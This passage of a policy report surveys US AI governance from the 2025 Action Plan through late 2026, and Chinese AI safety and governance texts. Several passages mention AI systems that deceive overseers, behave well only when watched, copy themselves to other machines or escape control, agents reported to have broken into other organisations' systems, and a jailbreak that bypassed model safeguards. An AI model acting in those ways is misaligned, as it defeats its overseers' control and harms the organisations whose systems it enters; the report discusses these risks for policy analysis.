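The order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required them to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy, for the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind. The review could cover the 2024 memorandum, because Biden had issued it to fulfil a directive in Order 14110. The OECD entry calls the change a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risk and towards removing regulatory barriers.

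### The institute loses the word "safety"

Defenders of the AI Safety Institute expected trouble, and by March 2025 they had started to argue for government testing in the terms most likely to persuade the new administration. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) defended the institute in a comment to the White House science office. It cited both the institute's value in evaluating foreign models and the risk that advanced biological and cyber abilities could severely harm national security.

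In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published on 23 July, gave the center a long list of jobs, which had changed since the 2024 memorandum.

CAISI kept the central task of evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The list of dangers for American models now named cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities" and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It left out malicious behaviour that a model carries out on its own and the automated creation of other dangerous models, both of which had been explicit subjects for testing in 2024. The phrase "malicious behavior" appears a few lines later, but it refers to adversaries' AI systems, which CAISI was to check for backdoors and foreign influence.

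CAISI, originally set up to examine the safety of domestic models, also took on new kinds of tasks. It would study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, assess the state of international competition and help American developers guard against spies and insiders.

### Inside the Action Plan

The plan's full title begins "Winning the Race". Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then acting as national security adviser. They opened by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which they compared to the space race. They argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. They also quoted Vance's Paris speech against regulation. Ford (2025) noted in *White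 House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal site Lawfare, that the plan treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security.

The first of the plan's three pillars is faster innovation. Agencies would look for rules to repeal, and federal funders would consider whether a state's AI laws were burdensome before giving it money. The second is infrastructure, chiefly data centres, chip factories and electricity, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The third is international diplomacy and security, which covers exports to allies, export controls against adversaries and the testing of frontier models.

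In *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, the law firm McDermott called the plan's items "nonbinding policy goals", though most of them name a lead agency.

The table lists the serious dangers that the White House named, with the source it gave for each.

| Danger | Where it comes from | Main recommendation | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons | Hostile use of frontier models | Test models together with their developers | Diplomacy and security |
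| Engineered pathogens | Malicious buyers of synthetic DNA and RNA | Make federally funded institutions use suppliers that screen orders and customers | Diplomacy and security |
| Backdoors and hidden influence in foreign AI | Adversaries | Evaluate their systems | Diplomacy and security |
| Theft of American AI | Hackers and insiders | Help developers protect it | Innovation |
| Models whose behaviour is hard to predict | The systems themselves | Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness | Innovation |
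| Disruption of critical services | AI systems that fail | Add AI to incident-response plans | Infrastructure |
| "Emerging and unforeseen risks" | Not stated | No separate action | Introduction only |

Four of the seven dangers come from hostile people or states. The White House justified even the testing of American models by pointing to foreign threats, reasoning that because the United States leads, the risks in its models "are likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. This is a sensible reason to test under any administration, but it treats a dangerous ability found in a domestic laboratory mainly as a warning about adversaries.

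The passage on unpredictable models comes closest to the concern about loss of control. The White House admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, on control systems, resistance to attack and interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does).

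The stated reason is military, since commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap from a Georgetown University research centre, identifies the same motive. Good research on control would help prevent loss of control whatever its sponsors' motive, but the motive could affect which research they fund. A general wants to know that a drone will follow its orders, while a researcher worried about catastrophe wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it believes it is being watched.

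The incident-response section has a similar limit. It provides for systems that "fail" and for keeping essential services running when they do, but it does not describe an emergency in which an AI agent works properly while pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

The Action Plan's introduction promises to monitor unforeseen risks, which it says "will require constant vigilance". No later section addresses them by name. The closest provision is the testing of frontier models for national security risks "as they emerge", which officials could presumably have extended to other unforeseen risks.

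Some of the plan's aims also conflict with its precautions. The White House wanted American companies to release leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because such models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". It left the decision to release one entirely to the developer. A company can't take back the weights once it has published them, so if testers later find that the model helps people make a pathogen, it is too late to prevent access. The section on open models does not mention this problem.

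### Rivals and allies

The plan presents China mainly as a competitor, a source of suspect models, a possible thief and a bad influence, and never presents rivals as possible partners against a shared danger. In a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complained that too many efforts at bodies such as the United Nations had favoured burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It supported cooperation among "like-minded nations", and the plan contains no equivalent of Order 14110's phrase "including our competitors". China published its own action plan three days later.

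The plan's biosecurity section would have been an obvious place for an offer to rivals. In it, the White House called international adoption of screening tools essential and proposed to work on this with "allies and partners". The United States has a strong selfish reason to include unfriendly countries too, because a pathogen made with an unscreened order in one of them could still spread to the United States. Screening would also do very little to reduce the American lead in AI.

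The AI Action Plan proposed exporting the full range of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It called failing to meet this demand an "unforced error" that would drive customers to rivals. This helps to explain why the Diffusion Framework, with its caps on about 120 countries, did not fit the new strategy. The plan also expected allies to adopt American export controls. If they undercut those controls, the White House was prepared to impose secondary tariffs and restrict foreign goods made with American technology.

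"Dominance" is an awkward word to use when asking allies to adopt American technology. The White House argued that exports would stop rivals from making America's allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". But American technology is also foreign to the French and South Korean governments, and a supplier that says it intends to dominate, and threatens tariffs, gives its customers a reason to keep an alternative. If they do, the alliance that the plan depends on would be smaller, and so would the group of countries using common safety standards.

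One reply is that allies choose technology for its quality and price, and few of them could have built a rival to American models in 2025, so they may have disliked the word and bought the product anyway. However, trust matters more for safety than for sales, because a country can use a chip without confiding in the seller but cannot usefully share the results of dangerous tests without confiding in whoever receives them.

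### Was safety dropped or renamed?

On one reading, the government abandoned safety in 2025. The reporting duty lost its legal basis, the AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety" from its name, and the new policy statement did not discuss danger. The Action Plan does not use the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control". It says Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and counts his approach among the "dangerous actions" that Trump had rescinded.

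On the other reading, the work continued as national security work. Some of the groups that had pressed for government oversight took roughly this view. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* said that many provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus, and praised policies that would "increase oversight and mitigate risks" without giving up the lead. It objected to other parts, including the penalties for states with strict AI laws. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the research agenda on interpretability, control and evaluation as ambitious and far-reaching. Both groups had already argued for such measures, so they had reason to be pleased, but they had also read the plan closely.

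The second reading fits the evidence on misuse well. The 2023 order, the 2024 memorandum and the 2025 plan all include tests for cyber and weapons abilities, and these tests were voluntary under the memorandum as well as the plan. On biology, the White House even proposed a strict rule under which institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen their customers, with enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation". Biden's requirement also only obliged companies to report, and did not by itself stop any of them from releasing a model.

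It holds up much less well for loss of control. In 2023 and 2024 the government described models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or act maliciously on their own as risks to test for in American laboratories. In 2025 it treated the unpredictability of its own models as a research problem that hindered military use. An action plan is not exhaustive, and CAISI could still examine such behaviour if a developer agreed. But loss of control was no longer among the official reasons for testing.

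An administration focused on winning the AI race could continue efforts to prevent misuse, and even tighten them, without slowing American laboratories. But if its strategy defines danger in terms of adversaries, officials have little basis for asking a company to hold back its best model.

If a company had tested a model above the 10^26 threshold in late 2024 and caught it copying itself to another machine, Order 14110 would have required the company to tell the government about the result and what it had done in response. In August 2025, the company could have reported the same result to CAISI, and a responsible company might well have done so, but neither Order 14179 nor the Action Plan required it to.

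## What has the United States added since the AI Action Plan?

Between December 2025 and December 2026, President Trump signed three executive orders affecting advanced AI. His officials also sent Congress a plan for legislation, ordered one company to keep its best models from foreigners, and reached a voluntary agreement with six companies. The declared aim was still to win the AI race, as in the Action Plan. But from June 2026 officials also had to deal with dangers in models that American companies had built.

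### The order against state laws

After the federal reporting duty ended, the states were the most likely source of binding rules for AI companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to limit state regulation of AI, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation".

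Trump gave three reasons for acting against state AI laws. He said that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. His example of ideological bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. None of these reasons is about safety. The first is a real problem whatever the laws' purpose, since filing a different incident report in every state is extra work that makes no one safer. But a single strict national standard would also solve that problem, and Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" one.

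The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, but it does not itself strike down any of them. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. The list had to include laws that might compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. That criterion matters most for catastrophic risk because it could cover laws that require developers to report dangerous test results. But Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws.

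President Trump also wanted a bill from Congress, which had already failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026. The recommendations are not binding, and CSET found that frontier risks were "not a major focus". The section on national security only asks agencies to understand the issues and plan for them.

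The White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, restricting the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, and holding developers liable for what third parties do with their models. The first and last of these bans would directly limit what states can do about catastrophic risk. States could not require a laboratory to test for loss of control before it trains a stronger model. Without liability for third parties' crimes, they would also have one less way to make developers guard against misuse by terrorists. CSET reads the proposal as a sign that the administration would prefer Congress to ban such state rules without writing federal ones.

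Republicans did not all agree on the terms. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and override state laws only where they conflict with its protections.

### A voluntary look before release

By June the administration was worried more specifically about frontier models' ability to attack computer systems. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. Trump wrote in it that advanced AI strengthens the country but also brings "new national security considerations".

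Its third section covers the models themselves. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then ask whether its unfinished model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

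This is a capability threshold of the kind the Seoul ministers had hoped to agree on, but the order sets one only for cyberattacks, not for biological weapons or models that evade human control. Because the test is classified, a foreign government cannot use it to check whether American companies are showing restraint. A developer that never asks faces no consequence under the order, and Trump specified that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

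### Two models withdrawn in June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department demanded a licence anyway, under a different law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement that this included its own foreign staff. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

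Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two official grounds for the controls. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation covering products that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to press reports the firm cites, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

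LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic complained of receiving only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of bypassing a model's safeguards). The company did not think this justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Two days before the letter, it had itself called for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks.

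The legal basis is also open to doubt. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the Commerce Department had advised industry three times since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. They add that a concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously justify a rule for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5. The same day another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This roughly matched the scheme in Order 14409. The developer had a strong reason to volunteer, because a competitor had just lost its two best products.

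The administration was therefore willing to give up an American company's sales, and perhaps some of the country's commercial lead, to prevent misuse. Neither Biden's reporting duty nor the Action Plan had gone that far. But Lutnick's letter treated the danger as foreign and did not restrict American criminals, who could have used the same jailbreak. Export law is also a poor tool against a model whose own behaviour is dangerous, whoever uses it.

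Officials may have had other motives too. The government had already put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, defended the June order by saying some things were more important than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

### A new name for AI

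On 29 September 2026 Trump signed two documents that share little besides the term "Super Intelligence". One was Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports. The order refers to the technology's "limitless opportunities" and mentions no dangers.

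President Trump has ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence." "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). Hindustan Times reports that the change was meant to improve the technology's poor public image, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

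The order does not impose duties on private companies or change any statute, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House regards people who still use the old term as "THE ENEMY", but the order sets no penalty for them.

For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. This makes American documents harder to interpret, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, while the federal term also covers much simpler software, probably including spam filters.

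The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's frontier systems. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, so he could submit it privately. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which summarises a White House statement issued five days after the deadline, does not mention a definition. Only Congress could give a new definition the force of law. If it did, laws that now apply to "artificial intelligence" could cover more or fewer systems.

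### The White House Accord

The other document of 29 September was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

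The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
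- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that any problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". Arnold & Porter thinks it may still have legal effects, because a company that breaks a public promise could face a case for deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, for misleading investors. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as normal care, even for companies that never signed.

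The four commitments do not use the word "catastrophic" or set a scale of harm. But they again address the possibility that a model does something dangerous that nobody asked for, which the Action Plan had left out of its reasons for testing. The Accord followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

If one of the six companies caught a model copying itself to another machine, the internal team would have to get the fault fixed, the auditor would assess whether the controls had worked, and the board committee would receive the reports. But none of the four commitments requires the company to tell the government, though Biden's 2023 order did. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies are to meet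 regularly and write the standards themselves, though the signatories said that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head and three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, whose center CAISI tests frontier models. But the Federal Trade Commission can bring cases over deceptive practices, so it could enforce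 the Accord.

Trump's announcement was about leading, but the Force's early work also dealt with danger. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, reports that the Force adopted a charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The article also says the Force has 120 days to examine risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should have in regulating AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027.

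Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for the Accord, CNA reports, citing the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The wording is soft, and even if every company meets these dates, the committees will first review compliance four months after the signing.

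### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are hard to reconcile. In September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Around the same time he told Fox News, "We have guardrails", and said as evidence that the government had shut Anthropic down "fast" three months earlier, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. The newspaper took this to mean the ban on government contracts, though the timing fits the June letter better. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) sums up his position as a belief that nobody can put the brakes on AI.

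On 8 November CBS broadcast a *60 Minutes* interview with Trump. The columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. "I don't mind guardrails," Trump replied, but he did not want rules that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, in The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He said he would work with Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. He did not say which guardrails he would accept.

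Douthat also reminded him that some heads of AI companies talk of a 10 percent chance that the technology will destroy humanity. According to Lautier's critical French commentary, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, he answered that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was less real than people say, and that the Justice Department could manage it.

Those are two separate arguments, and a rough calculation shows why Trump might want both. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies means about 34 million expected American deaths. Valued at $7 million each, the low official figure that Shulman and Thornley used, those deaths amount to about $238 trillion, roughly twice the world's yearly output. No gain from leading the race could plausibly make up for that loss. A president who accepted the 10 percent estimate and cared only about Americans would hold back, if doing so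 removed the danger.

Trump argues that it would not, because China would go ahead, and that the 10 percent is far too high. The second argument, if correct, makes the first almost unnecessary. The argument about China, on its own, supports racing only as long as Washington cannot persuade Beijing to hold back too.

Trump also said that "China has no guardrails", as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Douthat objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump agreed that whatever President Xi says there is law. By that account, Xi could impose restraint faster than any American president, which makes China a more promising partner for an agreement than Trump's first remark implies.

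### Who checks the companies?

The table sets the American documents since the Action Plan side by side.

| Date | Document | Whom it binds | Severe harms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Federal agencies | None |
| March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Nobody | Unspecified national security concerns |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; companies may take part | Cyberattacks |
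| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department letter | Anthropic | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Federal agencies | None |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Nobody, in law | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that enter systems in unintended ways |

Only the Commerce letter imposed a legal duty on an AI company, so critics say the government has left the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the September meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A Newsweek commentary listed by Newsroom America calls morality a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Lautier writes that Trump objects to every guardrail written so far.

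Critics can also point to the Accord's design. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. A company that delays a model because of a bad audit cannot know whether its competitors would do the same. Racing states have the same problem in Abraham and colleagues' model, where restraint depends on verification.

Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing, according to CBS News. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance also defended working with the companies instead of regulating them. Kupor gave a fuller defence in a CNBC interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* covers. He said the goal was "to make sure that we continue to win" and to do so responsibly. He argued that slowing down would not stop adversaries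 from advancing and that there was "no magical kill switch". He also said that companies already answer to product-liability law and that the Force was considering how officials could verify safety claims independently. He promised that officials would not simply take a company's word that it had tested its models.

Kupor's point about adversaries is a fair objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to compulsory audits, which would delay a leading laboratory only slightly. Liability law takes effect after the harm, and a company that had helped cause a catastrophe could not compensate the victims.

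His promise of verification would do the most to answer the critics. Officials who could read the audits would learn about a dangerous model before its release, and could compare how cautious different companies are. None of the milestones CNA lists from the 3 December meeting gives officials the right to read the audits.

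## Does China treat advanced AI as a common danger, a race, or both?

When China's leaders address the world, they mostly describe AI as a benefit that countries should share and govern together. In plans for their own officials, they describe a fierce international contest in which China must rely on itself. Their most detailed account of catastrophic risk is in a non-binding technical framework. Any judgment of how much weight China gives to shared danger therefore depends on which texts a reader trusts and on how the reader interprets a few words that translate badly, above all "controllable".

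### Texts for the world

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The US Commerce Department had announced tighter limits on AI chips for China a day earlier, International Business Times reported. The Bletchley summit opened two weeks after Xi's announcement.

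In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China's government told developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also called for joint work against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. It mentioned "unpredictable risks" but did not say how severe they could be.

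Much of the rest of the text concerns access to the technology. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but it came so soon after the new chip limits that most diplomats would have understood that the United States was the target. China wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, and supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern it.

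China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan to win the AI race. The tenth of the Chinese plan's 13 points covers safety. It calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, emergency response, research on interpretability and "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Earlier points cover infrastructure, data, energy and the use of AI across industry.

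The plan's points may not be listed in order of priority, so its wording is better evidence. The plan twice lists controllability among its aims, but it does not use the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control". It also does not mention weapons or, unlike the 2023 text, terrorists. China's message to the world about severe harms had become vaguer in two years.

Point 11 of the plan makes the UN "the main channel" for governing AI and supports the scientific panel and global dialogue that the General Assembly created a month later. Point 12 proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", under which one country would accept another's test results. Two rivals could then each learn something about the other's models without relying on its public statements. But the plan lists these platforms, along with joint laboratories and training courses, as ways for leading countries to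 help developing ones. It does not propose that the leading powers check each other or slow down.

### Texts for officials

China's ambition to lead in AI predates Washington's sweeping chip controls by years, so it is not simply a reaction to them. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, sets priorities for the whole economy until 2030. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the planners write that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever" and that China must "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". They want much greater self-reliance in science and technology, research spending that grows by more than 7 percent a year, and "a leading or co-leading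 position globally in more fields". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership.

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the plan from a Stanford University project, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He found "striking similarities" with the American AI Action Plan, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed it up, and favour open models despite the safety risks. The Chinese plan even uses military metaphors, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions". The largest difference he saw was in the role of the state, which will organise chips, computing networks and data in China but mainly remove rules in the United States.

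But China and the United States may not be running quite the same race. China's AI Plus programme, for which the government issued guidance in the summer of 2025, aims to put AI to work in industry, science, culture and public services. Chorzempa noted the common picture of American laboratories racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) while Chinese ones follow fast and spread open models. A contest to install existing AI in more factories has no single finish line, unlike the race to AGI that Abraham and colleagues modelled, and winning it adds little to the chance of a catastrophe.

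That comforting conclusion may not hold. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, pointed out that the planners also want very large computing clusters and intend to "explore" the development of AGI. A close follower can also frighten the leader into hurrying, whatever the follower wants the technology for.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, describes China's "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a new industry grow and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge. She credits this tolerance with much of the early growth of China's internet economy and says the government now takes a similar stance on generative AI. The approach suits delivery apps, because the first accidents are survivable and officials can learn from them. It is less suitable for engineered pathogens or models that escape their developers, because the first event that prompts officials to act might be a catastrophe.

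### A framework that mentions escape

Chinese experts describe catastrophic risk for domestic readers, though not in the economic plans. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the country's main internet regulator, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's 2023 initiative. Version 2.0, released a year later, covers weapons, loss of control and open models in more depth, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

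Version 2.0 warns that training data include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists could extract. It recommends leaving sensitive data out of training. To guard against loss of control, it calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

The drafters' description of the danger is unusually vivid for an official text. They suppose that AI may make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "competing with humanity for control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reprints the passage. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, repeated the warning about self-awareness for general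 readers.

The ministers at Seoul had also worried about models that copy themselves, but they did not mention self-awareness. The danger does not depend on it, since a program can spread to other machines without being self-aware, as computer worms have done for decades. By tying loss of control to self-awareness, which may never emerge, the drafters risk making the danger sound more remote than it is.

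The framework has no legal force. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk guidance from the American standards agency, but they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had published a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

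Sheehan and Singer describe control over politically sensitive content as the "core driver" of the rules that have bound Chinese developers so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They do not expect that to change, and they judge that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice".

They also think the framework is mainly for domestic readers. The internet regulator launched version 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week, and a week later China took a different proposal to the UN, on spreading AI through the economy. The strongest warnings are not in the diplomatic texts, where they would be if Chinese officials wrote about catastrophe only to impress foreigners. This evidence is only suggestive, because TC260 also issued an official English translation, and the diplomatic texts may say less about rogue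 models because developing countries with no frontier laboratory have little use for such warnings.

### Four ways to be "controllable"

Nearly every Chinese text on AI promises that the technology will be safe and controllable. Both words are ambiguous. Sheehan and Singer explain that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. It can cover anything from software flaws to forbidden political topics. When the Communist Party's leadership decided in July 2024 to set up a supervision system for AI *anquan*, it grouped the system with pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

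In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that "controllable" (*kekong*) may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Five-Year Plan uses it in the last sense when it asks for "self-reliant, controllable" inputs, meaning chips and equipment that Washington cannot cut off. The word can also mean that people can direct and stop an AI system.

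A model could run on Chinese chips, resist hackers and never discuss a banned subject, yet during a test copy itself to an outside server and ignore an order to stop. It would count as controllable politically, technically and commercially, but it would still be the kind of system that the Bletchley signatories feared.

"Loss of control" (*shikong*) is a newer term in official texts and not much clearer. The Tsinghua glossary, by the military-law scholar Li Qiang, notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of it. Under Li's proposed definition, control is lost when a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Almost any malfunction would meet the first condition.

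Li also shows that the framework's drafters use *shikong* in a different sense, to mean the spread of weapons knowledge to terrorists, which most English-language documents would call misuse. An official who promises to prevent *shikong* could therefore be thinking of criminals using a chatbot rather than a model that its developers cannot stop.

Li suggests borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" if it funds, equips and helps to plan the group's operations, and "effective control" only if it ordered the particular act. Under these tests, a company that builds an AI agent and sets its task could have overall control over the agent, while nobody had effective control over a break-in it committed while doing the task. This distinction would be useful to investigators in any country.

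### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. The full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), makes four recommendations, in this order: openness and growth, security, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance.

In the passage on security, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, prevent malicious use and ensure that it is "always under human control". Near the end he called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

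Arcesati identified this as Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. In January, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, he had spoken of losing control of future technologies in general. Arcesati thought "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in the design of models, which could mean that he worries about unpredictable behaviour. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that leaders used to mention safety at the bottom of their remarks, and that its new prominence was "a subtle but meaningful posture shift".

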